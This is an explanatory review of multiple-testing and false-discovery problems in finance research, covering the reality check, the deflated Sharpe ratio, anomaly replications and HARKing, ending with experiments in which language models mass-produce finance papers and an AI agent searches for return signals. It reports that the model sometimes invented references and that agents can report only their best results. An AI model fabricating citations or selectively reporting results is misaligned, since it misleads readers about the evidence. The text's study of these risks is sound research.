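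For example, suppose 1,000 stocks are fairly priced, their luck is independent, and a characteristic has a correlation of only 0.1 with that luck. The characteristic accounts for just 1% of the variation between individual stocks. But when the stocks are sorted into deciles by that characteristic, averaging the 100 stocks in each decile removes most of the noise and leaves the bias from the choice of characteristic. The difference between the top and bottom deciles will have a t-statistic of about 2.5, even though no stock is mispriced. Lo and MacKinlay expected this kind of bias to grow with the number of studies in a field.

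Sullivan and colleagues studied technical trading rules, which base decisions to buy or sell on past prices or trading volume. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had earlier tested 26 of these rules on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986, and all of them outperformed holding cash. The three researchers had not searched through thousands of rules, but investors had been trying rules for a century, and the ones that happened to do well were more likely to reach textbooks and researchers. A fair test had to include the forgotten rules too, so Sullivan and colleagues assembled 7,846 rules.

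They used White's reality check, which estimates how well the best of these rules would perform if none of them had any value.

1. For every rule, calculate the average daily return above the benchmark, which here means staying out of the market. Record the highest average.
2. Create an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with replacement. Draw them in short runs to preserve patterns from one day to the next, and use the same days for every rule so that similar rules still succeed and fail together.
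3. Calculate each rule's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any genuine advantage and leaves only luck. Record the highest result.
4. Repeat the last two steps, here 500 times. The p-value is the proportion of artificial histories in which the best result is at least as high as the best real average.

The method resamples all the rules together, so it does not require them to be independent. The table compares its p-values with those from testing the best rule as if it were the only one tried.

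| Data | Best rule's annual return | p-value for that rule alone | p-value after the reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

In the later Dow data, one rule looked highly significant on its own, but if every rule tested were worthless, the best of them would still do as well about a third of the time. The best rule from the earlier period passed the test, so its record was not just the luckiest result from 7,846 rules. Even so, investors could not necessarily have profited from it. Over the full century to 1996, the same rule, based on a five-day average of prices, made 6,310 trades with an average gain of 0.29%, so trading costs of 0.29% per trade would have cancelled out the profit.

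Sullivan and colleagues also added the rules one at a time to see how the p-value changed. In the data for 1915 to 1938, an early rule remained the best through the first 500, but its p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.097 as they added the others. The p-value then fell below 0.002 when they added a better rule. The evidence for a rule thus depends partly on tests of other rules, which a paper about that one rule might never mention. The reality check also corrects only for the rules in the set, so it would not account for a quite different kind of rule that investors had tried and abandoned.

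### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The reality check needs the returns of every candidate strategy. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that needs only summary statistics for the search, along with the returns of the chosen strategy. It compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio with the highest ratio one would expect from the same number of worthless strategies. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula in two parts:

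SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²) )

The expression in square brackets is the expected maximum from the best-of-many calculation. N is the number of independent trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. SR₀ is therefore the expected ratio of the luckiest worthless strategy. SR is the chosen strategy's ratio per period, not annualised, and T is the number of returns. The denominator adjusts for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. γ₃ measures their skewness, and γ₄ measures their kurtosis, or how often extreme values occur. Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and analysts commonly look for a value above 0.95.

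For a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of normally distributed monthly returns, the formula gives 0.999 if no other strategy was tried, because SR₀ is then zero. If the strategy was the best of ten, and the ten Sharpe ratios varied only as much as chance would make them, the same returns give 0.94. The figure falls to 0.73 for the best of 100 and 0.46 for the best of 1,000.

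*Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes the deflated Sharpe ratio as the likelihood that the true Sharpe ratio is positive. Strictly, it is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio was SR₀ would have produced a lower measured ratio than the one observed. Like a p-value, it ignores the prior probability that the strategy works. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list five common errors, including confusing p-values with the probability that an investment works and failing to adjust for multiple testing.

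The number of trials is the hardest input to obtain. Researchers seldom record it, and even a complete list does not show how many trials were independent. One solution is to group strategies with similar returns and count each group once. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used this method to reduce 2,304 trials to 9. The chosen strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 against a threshold of 0.11, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.40. If all 2,304 trials had counted as independent, with the same variance between them, the threshold would have been about 0.25 and the deflated ratio about 0.02. The strategy fails either way, but a stronger one could pass or fail depending on how the analyst groups the trials.

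Some recent projects keep a ledger of trials instead of relying on memory. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes both N and V from an automatic record of every distinct strategy that an AI-driven search evaluated. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 545 trials in its ledger but only 139 days of test data. The threshold for one of its strategies was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, equivalent to an annual ratio above 4, and none of its strategies came close. *QuantCortex* (2026) had an incomplete history of trials, so it reported only ordinary performance figures, without correcting for the search.

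### 316 factors and an unknown number of failures

A research team can record all its own trials, but nobody did so for the academic literature. The nearest substitute is Harvey and colleagues' census of factors, their term for the variables that researchers have proposed to explain why some stocks earn higher returns than others. They searched mainly the leading journals in finance, economics and accounting. For each factor, they included the paper that proposed it and the first paper to test it, but not the many later studies that tested it in other countries or periods. The census covers 316 factors from 313 articles, 63 of which were still working papers.

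Most of the 316 factors had appeared within the previous ten years. The economist John Cochrane had already called them "a zoo of new factors" in 2011. Some are closely related, such as the four versions of idiosyncratic volatility, the part of a stock's price movement that the market does not explain. By 2019 Harvey and Liu had counted more than 400 factors in top journals and described the rate of production as "out of control".

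The 316 factors overlap, so they represent fewer than 316 independent ideas. But researchers almost certainly tested more than 316 factors. Harvey and colleagues left out most working papers and many variants of the same measure, and most importantly, they could not count factors that were tested but never published. They give a hypothetical example in which researchers test 700 factors and publish 100, of which 50 are false. A reader who counted tests from the journals would miss 600 of them.

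The best-of-many calculation shows roughly how much the missing tests matter. Among 316 independent worthless factors, the largest t-statistic would be about 2.9 on average. If researchers had tried ten times as many, it would be about 3.6. Harvey and colleagues proposed that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3, and considered even that lenient.

Another way to deal with an unknown number of attempts is to generate the candidates systematically. In 2017 Yan and Zheng constructed about 18,000 signals by combining items from company accounts according to fixed rules, then used a bootstrap to judge the strongest against the whole set. If the signals were all worthless and independent, about 900 would pass the 0.05 threshold and the largest t-statistic would be about 4. Yan and Zheng concluded that many of the signals predicted returns too well for chance to explain. They knew how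 many candidates they had tested, which is unknown for the published factors, but other researchers had already studied the same accounts and stock prices for decades. AI agents now search the same history. The agent in *Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed 280 signals and tested them on data from 1963 to 2024.

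## Whether the published anomalies were false

Harvey and colleagues' census counted 316 factors but could not show how many were real. Researchers have since retested hundreds of published anomalies on American stocks, and their estimates of the share that hold up range from 18% to 98%. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as failure.

A strategy of buying companies whose inventories grow slowly and selling short those whose inventories grow quickly could disappoint an investor today for any of four reasons. The pattern in returns behind it may never have existed, so that the original return was luck. The pattern may have been real until investors learned of it and their trading eliminated it. It may exist only among tiny companies, which account for little of the market's value. Or it may persist everywhere but earn less than it costs to trade on. All four matter to investors, but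 only the first makes the original finding a false discovery.

### Re-testing the same history

Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 anomalies with one standard procedure. They weighted companies by market value and set the boundaries between groups using only New York Stock Exchange companies. Both choices limit the influence of microcaps, the companies that would rank in the bottom fifth of that exchange by size. Of the anomalies, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78, a threshold that allows for multiple testing. The failure rate was highest for trading frictions, a group that includes measures of liquidity and trading volume, where 96% failed to reach 1.96.

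Microcaps are about 60% of listed American companies but only 3% of total market value, so they make up most of an equally weighted portfolio. In *Dissecting Anomalies*, Fama and French found an asset growth anomaly among microcaps and small companies but not among big ones. A test that weights companies by market value may reject such a pattern even though it is real for most companies.

Weighting explains only part of the failure rate. When Hou and colleagues used equal weights, included microcaps and kept to the original sample periods, 43% of the anomalies still failed. Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, attribute much of the failure to the list of anomalies. Its 452 entries come from only 240 company characteristics, because Hou and colleagues counted different rebalancing frequencies separately. The original papers clearly showed a significant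 return difference for just 118 of these characteristics. Chen and Zimmermann reproduced 117 of them, and the other had a t-statistic of 1.93.

"Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing" repeats tests of 319 firm characteristics from earlier research on stock returns, following the original methods and sample periods as closely as possible. The original evidence was clear for 161 of them, and 158 of those (98%) again had t-statistics above 1.96. This makes widespread coding errors or invented results unlikely. It does not rule out luck, because a chance pattern reappears whenever someone repeats the same test on the same data.

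In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) started from Hou and colleagues' 35% pass rate for anomalies and recorded how it changed as they revised the method.

| Step | Share of factors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that the original papers did not find significant | 61.3% |
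| Test alpha against the market instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add a standard multiple-testing correction | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% |
| Extend the Bayesian model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

Switching from raw returns to alpha adds 21 percentage points without any new data. Jensen and colleagues defend the switch with the example of low-beta stocks, which move less than the market. Theory predicts that buying these and selling high-beta stocks will earn a raw return near zero or below, but a positive return after adjusting for risk. A test of raw returns would count this result as a failure even though it supports the theory. Still, alpha against the market alone is a lenient standard. Most of the mined signals that had passed Novy-Marx and Velikov's other tests lost significance when adjusted for six known factors.

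The Bayesian model starts from the assumption that alphas are zero on average, which pulls every estimate towards zero. It also uses evidence about each factor to estimate the others, so if one measure of cheapness predicts returns, the evidence for similar measures becomes stronger. Jensen and colleagues therefore treat the large number of factors as a strength. They group their 153 factors into 13 themes, with high correlations inside each theme. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) lists weak correlation between predictors as an established fact, but the two descriptions are compatible because most pairs of predictors come from different themes.

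The model's estimate of the share of false discoveries is 0.1%. About 80% of the American factors still pass under more sceptical priors that allow for publication bias. Kelly and Pedersen work at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies, but the team has published its code and data.

The global figure weights each country by the size of its stock market, so large markets dominate it, and results in a small market could be quite different. In *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market*, 83% of 469 anomaly variables failed with value weights, and testing alpha instead of raw returns did not help. But mainland China's exchanges opened only in 1990, and with 25 years of data, a test would detect the inventory strategy's 0.4% a month only about 41% of the time. Many real patterns would therefore fail there too.

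### Returns after the original sample

New data can separate luck from a real pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 predictors on data from after the samples in which researchers had found them. As Jensen and colleagues report, returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. If every predictor had been luck, the average return would have fallen to about zero once the sample ended. The further drop after publication could be due to investors trading on the papers.

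Some decline in returns is normal even for real patterns, because researchers notice strategies after good luck has raised their returns. Suppose the true average returns of candidate strategies follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2% a month. The inventory strategy's measured return was 0.4% a month, with a standard error of 0.18%. The best estimate of its true return is then about 0.22% a month, 45% below the measured return. Jensen and colleagues found that the actual decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, which could reflect either trading or data mining.

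An overfitted pattern should weaken when its sample ends, whatever the decade. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) scaled each published predictor's original return to 100, then jointly estimated how returns changed after the sample ended and after 2004. For predictors without a risk-based explanation, the end of the sample made almost no difference (a rise of 0.7 points), while returns after 2004 were about 60 points lower. The standard error on the 0.7 is 14.5 points, so a moderate effect of overfitting remains possible, but the estimates fit a change in the market better than mass false discovery. Other researchers have attributed the decline since 2004 to the internet and to investors learning from academic papers.

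There is also evidence of overfitting. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that Sharpe ratios drop after the sample period, and that the drop is 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Faster trading or more data mining could explain that trend, but the drop also depends on variables tied directly to overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal.

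Commercial strategies have done worse than academic ones. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) compared the backtested and live results of 215 strategies sold by investment banks. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73%, with larger falls for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. The banks had chosen what to sell after seeing the backtests, so selection probably explains much of the gap, but the live periods may also have been unusually poor for such strategies.

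These declines don't include the full cost of trading. Chen and Zimmermann cite work by Chen and Velikov in which the gap between buying and selling prices wiped out most of the returns that remained after publication. High trading costs can also explain why a real pattern survives, since nobody can profit from the trades that would eliminate it.

### Estimating the false share

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve and one of the researchers behind the open-source dataset, has tried to put an upper limit on the share of false findings. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, starts from the formula for the false discovery rate and replaces the unknown share of false hypotheses with its highest possible value, 100%. This leaves:

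FDR ≤ 5% / (share of all tested predictors with a t-statistic above 2)

Journals don't show how many predictors researchers tested, because failed predictors stay unpublished. Chen instead used about 29,000 ratios that a computer had generated from company accounts without any theory. With stocks weighted equally, 33% of the ratios had t-statistics above 2 in either direction. Only about 5% would do so by chance if none had predictive power, so at most 15% of the significant results are false.

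A refinement lowers the limit. Worthless predictors have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time, but only 21.5% of the mined ratios fall in that range. Even if every ratio in that range were worthless, at most 56% (0.215/0.383) of all the mined ratios could be worthless. Multiplying 15% by 0.56 gives a limit of about 9%.

The result depends on the weighting. With value weights and raw returns, only 10.7% of the ratios pass, and the refined limit rises from 9% to 41%. Testing alpha against the market instead of raw returns lowers it to 22%. Most of the significant findings are still true under any of these limits, but a limit of 41% is far less reassuring.

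Applying the limit to published research requires two more assumptions. Chen assumes that researchers with theories find significant predictors at least as often as a blind search does. The 5% in the formula is correct only if each predictor gets one fixed test. If researchers had two independent tries at each, a false predictor would pass almost 10% of the time and the limit would nearly double. Chen's alternative method starts from the published t-statistics and assumes that weaker, unpublished ones are much more common. Across five collections of published results, it gives limits between 10% and 32%.

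Harvey and colleagues concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Chen argues that their own numbers do not support this. Of 296 significant published factors, 158 (53%) failed their strictest correction and 80 (27%) failed the most lenient. A strict correction excludes more false findings but also rejects many true ones, so a factor that fails it is unproven but not necessarily false. When Chen simulated Harvey and colleagues' preferred model, only about 9% of factors with t-statistics above 2 had a true return of zero. Some that missed the strictest threshold had true returns of 0.75% a month or more. The 9% is not a direct count, because it depends on estimates of the unpublished factors. Both sides can accept it and still disagree about how much proof a new factor needs.

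### The limits of p-hacking

Another test of the sceptical view is how much searching it requires. Chen (2021), in *The Limits of p‐Hacking*, supposes that all published factors are false and that 10,000 researchers each test eight new ones a day. At that rate, they would need hundreds of years to produce the published t-statistics.

Dozens of the published anomalies have t-statistics above 6. A worthless factor gets that far from zero about once in 500 million independent tests. Two dozen such results would take about 12 billion tests, and 10,000 researchers running eight tests a day would need about 400 years.

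About 100 published t-statistics exceed 4, a threshold that is much easier to reach by chance. One worthless factor in 16,000 reaches it, so the same researchers could produce 100 in about three weeks. But they would also produce some 70,000 results with t-statistics between 2 and 4, and journals would have had to reject nearly all of those while accepting the ones above 4. Chen considers such an abrupt preference implausible because journals published many factors with t-statistics between 2 and 4.

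The argument is strong evidence that luck alone did not produce the published anomalies, but it does not show that any particular factor with a t-statistic of 2.5 is real. It also depends on how human researchers work. In an earlier version, *The Limits of p-Hacking*, Chen (2019) considered the objection that computers can test factors far faster than people. Chen replied that journals also expect supporting results that researchers could not easily produce "using computing power alone", such as returns that rise steadily from one group to the next, alternative ways of constructing the factor and some kind of theory.

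AI research assistants undermine that reply because they can run the supporting tests and write the explanation. At the price Miao and colleagues recorded, about 1.6 cents per specification, finding a t-statistic above 4 by testing worthless, independent factors would cost about $250 on average. Finding one above 6 would cost about $8 million, although an agent could write an ordinary program to run the tests for much less. An agent could also easily automate the abrupt preference that Chen found implausible in journals, by discarding thousands of results with t-statistics between 2 and 4 and reporting only the highest.

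Agents can also combine signals after seeing how they performed, whereas Chen's model treats each factor as a fresh, independent draw. Suppose an agent tests 100 independent, worthless signals of equal volatility and reverses those with negative returns. The average t-statistic is then 0.8. An equal mixture of all 100 has the same average return but a tenth of the volatility, so its t-statistic is about 8. People can do this too. A reader who sees only the final formula cannot tell that it came from 100 attempts rather than one.

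The agent that Liu and colleagues built revised its signals over seven generations, partly by recombining themes. The share of significant signals rose from 44% in the first generation to 78% in the sixth, and the strongest t-statistic rose from 4.47 to 6.26. This improvement could come from learning something real about companies or from fitting chance patterns more closely, because the agent tested every revision on the same historical data. Liu and colleagues therefore rely on later checks. Of the 280 signals, 159 were significant in the predicted direction, 38 added information beyond the others, and about six to nine survived the strictest tests. Those tests used the same historical period, so they cannot fully replace new data.

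### Theory as a filter

Many economists expect theory to protect against data mining, because a pattern with a good economic explanation seems more likely to last. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing published predictors with the mined accounting ratios.

They took 242 variables, almost all from company accounts, and formed signals by dividing one variable by another, or the change in one variable by the earlier value of another. With 65 usable denominators and duplicates removed, this produced 29,315 signals. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the mined signals with t-statistics above 2 in that predictor's original sample, typically about 6,000. They scaled all average returns in the original sample to 1% a month, then compared the published and mined signals' returns after the sample ended.

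Published predictors kept 53% of their original return, and the mined signals kept 51%. The difference in return is 0.02% a month. Mined signals also weakened about as fast after the sample ended, although most had never appeared in a journal. Publication is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, unless investors found the same patterns independently or traded on similar published ones.

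Chen and colleagues took the 20 kinds of signal from the search that had the strongest results from 1963 to 1980, when journals had published very few predictors. All 20 matched themes from the later academic literature, such as investment, share issues and inventory growth. The signals' returns did not fall on average between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only about 40% of the original level.

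Blind searching did not work on every kind of data. Chen and colleagues also formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, and those that looked significant earned about zero afterwards. Accounting ratios had a much higher prior probability of predicting returns because they contain information about a company's business, which ticker letters do not. The number of signals tested was a poor guide to which search would fail, since the ratio search tested almost ten times as many.

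Predictors with risk-based explanations did worse than the rest. If investors earn more because they bear more risk, the return should last even after everyone knows about it. The original papers gave this kind of explanation for 36 of the 199 predictors that Chen and colleagues classified. These 36 lost 71% of their return after the sample period, compared with 42% for the others, though the difference is only marginally significant. Among predictors with mathematical models behind them, those with more rigorous models also did worse, but only 25 predictors had a model.

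These findings cover research published up to 2016 and compare averages, so they do not mean that a single mined ratio is as trustworthy as a single published predictor. The results also depend on the weighting. Chen and colleagues sorted the mined strategies each year by their past 30-year returns. The group with the most negative returns, which an investor could reverse, lost 17% of its strength in the following year with equal weights and 57% with value weights. Still, the comparison of averages suggests that the choice of data did more to keep out false predictors than researchers' explanations for them did.

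## Explanations written after the result: AI in the search for anomalies

Published predictors came with economic explanations, yet they held up barely better than ratios a computer had mined without any theory. This may be because researchers often write the explanation after seeing the result. Language models have made this step almost effortless. In one finance experiment, a model wrote hundreds of complete papers, each with a theory for a pattern that a computer had already found. In another, an agent had to state its theory before every test, but it had already seen results from the same data.

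### When a late hypothesis is weaker evidence

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined HARKing as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. A researcher who writes that she noticed a pattern and then thought of an explanation is not HARKing in this sense. The Embassy of Good Science, in *Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing)*, calls this transparent HARKing and does not regard it as misreporting. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* extends the term to taking a hypothesis from the literature after the results are in and to leaving out hypotheses that the results did not support. Kerr gave several reasons against HARKing but conceded that its harms might not exceed its benefits.

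Philosophers have long debated the broader question of whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicts than from facts it accommodates, meaning those it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory that predicts a surprising fact must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes offered an explanation for the disagreement. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and the extra support comes from that reason rather than from the timing. In statistical terms, such hypotheses have a higher prior.

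The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses two examples to show whether accommodation is harmless. In the first, a teacher averages her class's SAT scores and then proposes that the class average is that number. She built the hypothesis from the data, but the data still establish it, because a different average would have led her to a different hypothesis. In the second, a study compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations would appear by chance, so the researchers would have found a hypothesis that fit the data even if none of the experiences mattered.

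In an example from Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Nobody has reason to believe her, since she could have recited the results whatever they were. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. The chance of doing that by luck is 1 in 2^99, so she probably has some way of knowing, and her last prediction deserves attention. Marc Lange pointed out that this difference disappears if the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Someone who has watched them can then predict the next toss as credibly as someone who called them all in advance, because a simple rule is unlikely to fit 99 tosses by accident. Hitchcock and Sober accordingly suggest, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, that accommodation (fitting a theory to results already known) is a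 poor method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

John Worrall argues that evidence used to fill in a detail of a theory supports the completed theory only if there is independent reason to believe the rest. Suppose an economist already has good evidence that investors overreact to signs of growth. She can then infer from the poor returns of companies with fast-growing inventories that inventory growth is one of those signs. The returns alone cannot show that investors overreact, because other theories would fit them equally well.

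A late explanation can therefore leave the evidence for a pattern intact. If a researcher plans a single test of inventory growth, gets a t-statistic of 3 and thinks of a theory that evening, the theory lacks support, but the evidence that inventory growth predicts returns is just as strong. If inventory growth was instead the best of several thousand candidates, the pattern is in doubt too. In *The Problem of New Evidence*, Hitzig and Stegenga (2020) similarly consider p-hacking harmful in some cases but not all.

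### Four papers for every signal

Novy-Marx and Velikov's experiment completely separates the pattern from the explanation. They began with 31,460 mined accounting signals. Removing duplicates left 29,315, and requiring at least 30 companies at every date left 25,852. Of these, 19,834 had data up to December 2023, and 17,074 also had at least 360 months of history. A series of tests reduced these to 183, and a final comparison with closely related anomalies left 96.

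Novy-Marx and Velikov used language models only after the data mining, which took about a day. GPT-3.5-turbo named each signal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about it from a report of the test results. They put the writing time at less than a minute per paper. They instructed Claude to write an introduction with 300 words of "hypothesis development" followed by 300 words of results, so a reader would assume that the hypothesis came first. This is HARKing by Kerr's definition, and they credited the papers to a fictitious "I. M. Harking".

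Novy-Marx and Velikov later repeated the exercise with a newer model for the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026). Penn State's account, *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, gives the new totals and reports that the papers took roughly 12 hours.

| | Working paper, 2025 | Journal version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 96 | 95 |
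| Papers per signal | 3 | 4 |
| Total papers | 288 | 380 |
| Model that wrote them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.1 |

The missing signal had probably dropped out before the revision. The working paper's list of generated papers is labeled from "2024a" to "2024cr", which would make 96 entries, but it skips "2024ap" and has only 95.

In the later version, Novy-Marx and Velikov told the model which kind of theory to use in three of the four papers on each signal. One paper attributed the pattern to the slow spread of information, where investors take time to notice something in the accounts and prices adjust late. Another used a production-based theory, which links a stock's expected return to the company's investment decisions. A third used a consumption-based theory, in which investors demand higher returns from stocks that do badly when they have to cut their spending. The model chose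 the theory for the fourth paper.

These theories have different implications for investors. An extra return caused by slow-spreading information should shrink as investors become quicker, whereas one that compensates for risk should last. A return can have more than one cause, but each paper presents its own theory as the explanation. If the four theories were mutually exclusive, at most one could be right for each signal, and at least 285 of the 380 papers would give the wrong explanation even if every pattern were real.

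A model that can write a convincing case for any theory on request will do so about as often for a false theory as for a true one. Kamitani and Shirakawa's likelihood ratio Λ is then close to 1, so the written case should not make the reader believe the theory any more than before. A human economist who spent months looking for an explanation and failed would have learned something from the failure, but the model's instructions did not allow for failure.

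Some of the names GPT-3.5-turbo gave the signals fit their formulas poorly. It used "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" for the change in a company's common stock divided by its cost of goods sold, and "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow" for the change in common stock divided by receivables. Neither formula contains inventories, and the second doesn't contain cash flow. A current model would probably choose more accurate names, but that would make the papers more persuasive without making their theories any truer.

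The names also make the signals look more varied than they are. Of the 95 signals listed, 37 are the change in common stock divided by different accounting items, and another 22 are the change in long-term debt issues divided in the same way. A reader of 59 papers with titles such as "Equity Dilution Factor" and "Stock-Rental Discrepancy Signal" might not realise that they are about variations on two measures.

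The instructions also called for two or three citations per paragraph. In a preliminary check, Novy-Marx and Velikov found that most references to well-known papers were accurate, but that the model sometimes invented references to more specific or recent work. The real citations could also inflate citation counts. Each paper cited Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four, so if Google Scholar indexed all 288 papers in the first batch, Novy-Marx would gain at least 864 citations and Velikov at least 1,152.

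The patterns may still be real. The two economists vouch for the tests but not for the interpretations. Only 0.6% of the 17,074 candidates survived, so the number of survivors alone doesn't rule out luck. But accounting ratios found by data mining have, on average, kept about half their return in later data.

Novy-Marx and Velikov also defend hypotheses that come after the data. In the legend, Isaac Newton saw the apple fall before he thought of gravity. They note that journals encourage HARKing by asking for an "economic story" even when other economists could explain the result better. As a remedy, they propose judging a theory partly by new predictions that go beyond the finding it was designed to explain. Newton's theory, for example, also accounted for the tides and the motion of the planets. A theory that information spreads slowly might predict a stronger effect among companies that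 few analysts follow. This test works only if the researcher commits to the prediction before checking it, because an agent could easily test twenty such predictions and report only the two that succeeded.

### A mechanism before every test

Liu and colleagues designed their agent to start from a hypothesis. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked on eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, or investment and financing. For each pair, it proposed five signals in each of seven rounds, called generations, for a total of 280. It could build formulas only from 66 accounting variables and 24 operations, such as ratios, growth rates and moving averages. For every formula, it had to state the expected direction of the effect and give a reason for it.

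A fixed program then tested the formula on American stocks from 1963 to 2024, excluding microcaps. For each month, the main test ran a regression across companies to see whether a higher rank on the signal went with a higher return. It then averaged the monthly slopes and calculated a t-statistic for the average. A proposal succeeded if the t-statistic was beyond 1.96 in the predicted direction. The agent never saw the data and could not change the test, so it could not p-hack by switching the weights or the sample.

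Before each new generation, the program sent the model the t-statistics, Sharpe ratios and average returns of earlier proposals. The model therefore wrote each later mechanism before that mechanism's own test, but after dozens of related tests on the same stocks and years. Even the first generation's prompt included the best results from a separate set of signals that Liu and colleagues had tested on the same data without AI, and the model had been trained on a finance literature that largely describes this historical record.

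In one sequence, the agent changed its prediction after the results contradicted it. It first proposed that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would have higher returns. It tried two versions, and both were significant in the wrong direction, with t-statistics of about −2. The agent then reasoned that the important factor was heavy research spending. By the third generation, it had combined profitability with research spending relative to market value, producing a signal with a t-statistic of 4.90.

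Economists had already found that companies with high research spending tend to earn higher returns, so the revised idea may well be true. But the agent tested it on the same data that had suggested it. The agent also had a plausible reason for the original direction, and it found one for the opposite direction as soon as the result came out that way. An explanation given before a test is more informative than one given afterwards only to the extent that the result could still have surprised the agent.

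### Learning or fitting

Across the seven generations, the success rates of proposals were 44, 36, 50, 55, 75, 78 and 70%. In the first two generations, 28 of 70 valid proposals succeeded, compared with 89 of 120 in the last three. This increase is larger than one would expect from random variation if the proposals were unrelated. The feedback therefore clearly changed what the agent proposed, but this does not show that the agent learned more about companies.

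Liu and colleagues report that in later generations the agent often proposed close variants of signals that had already worked. Variants tested on the same data share the luck of the original. Suppose a worthless signal happens to have a t-statistic of 4, and the agent proposes another worthless signal whose monthly results have a 0.7 correlation with the first's. On the same data, the second signal has an expected t-statistic of 2.8 and about an 88% chance of exceeding 1.96. An agent could therefore reach a success rate like the one in the later generations by staying close to either a few lucky finds or a few real ones, and readers could not tell which from the success rate alone.

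The agent's changes were sometimes economically sensible. In the investment and financing pair, it began by multiplying measures of growth by measures of new borrowing. In the third generation it replaced new borrowing with total debt, reasoning that expansion is riskier for a company that already owes a lot, and the t-statistic was 4.35. The agent then replaced growth in all assets with growth in property, plant and equipment, and the t-statistic rose to 5.39. This second change may be a real improvement in the theory, or the new measure may fit this sample better by chance.

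Most of the signals seem to reflect known patterns rather than pure noise. Liu and colleagues selected, from the 159 successful signals, the 38 that added information within each pair of themes, and tested them further. Between 24 and 30 passed corrections for the number of signals tested, depending on the method, but far fewer added anything to what economists already knew.

| Further test | Signals that passed |
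|---|---|
| Significant in all seven periods examined | 12 of 38 |
| Significant after adjusting for five known factors | 8 of 38 |
| Significant alongside the ten most similar published anomalies | 9 of 34 |
| The same, with a t-statistic above 3 | 6 of 34 |

The five factors are the overall market, company size, cheapness, profitability and investment. Most of the agent's signals were new ways of capturing profitability and investment. Much of the rise in the success rate may therefore come from the agent moving towards effects already described in its training data. Liu and colleagues take a similar view of the agent's strengths. Proposals that adjusted a measure for a company's industry succeeded 74% of the time, though there were only 19, compared with 47% for those that relied on new economic insight.

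Liu and colleagues' summary figure of six to nine final survivors matches the number of signals that passed the comparison with published anomalies, nine at the usual threshold and six at the higher one. Only one signal passes all four rows of the table. In conference slides, they name two that "survive everything", but one of these, total debt multiplied by growth in property, plant and equipment, has a t-statistic of −0.37 after adjustment for the five factors.

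That signal, which the agent called UltimateAlphaComposite, came from the last generation. It adds a company's ranks on two measures, one combining debt with asset growth and the other combining new borrowing with growth in capital spending. Two earlier signals much like these components had five-factor t-statistics of 1.66 and 2.04. Mixing two such signals, if they were uncorrelated and equally volatile, would give a t-statistic of (1.66 + 2.04)/√2, or 2.62, and the composite's is 2.60. Averaging alone would therefore produce about the same gain, whether the components reflect real effects or luck.

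The signals also look weaker in recent years. Liu and colleagues report an average t-statistic of 4.64 before 2000 and 3.01 afterwards. Because the later period is shorter, the t-statistic would have dropped to about 3.8 even if the signals had stayed equally strong. Published anomalies also weakened over the same years. The agent had received results from the whole period up to 2024, so even the recent data cannot provide a fresh test.

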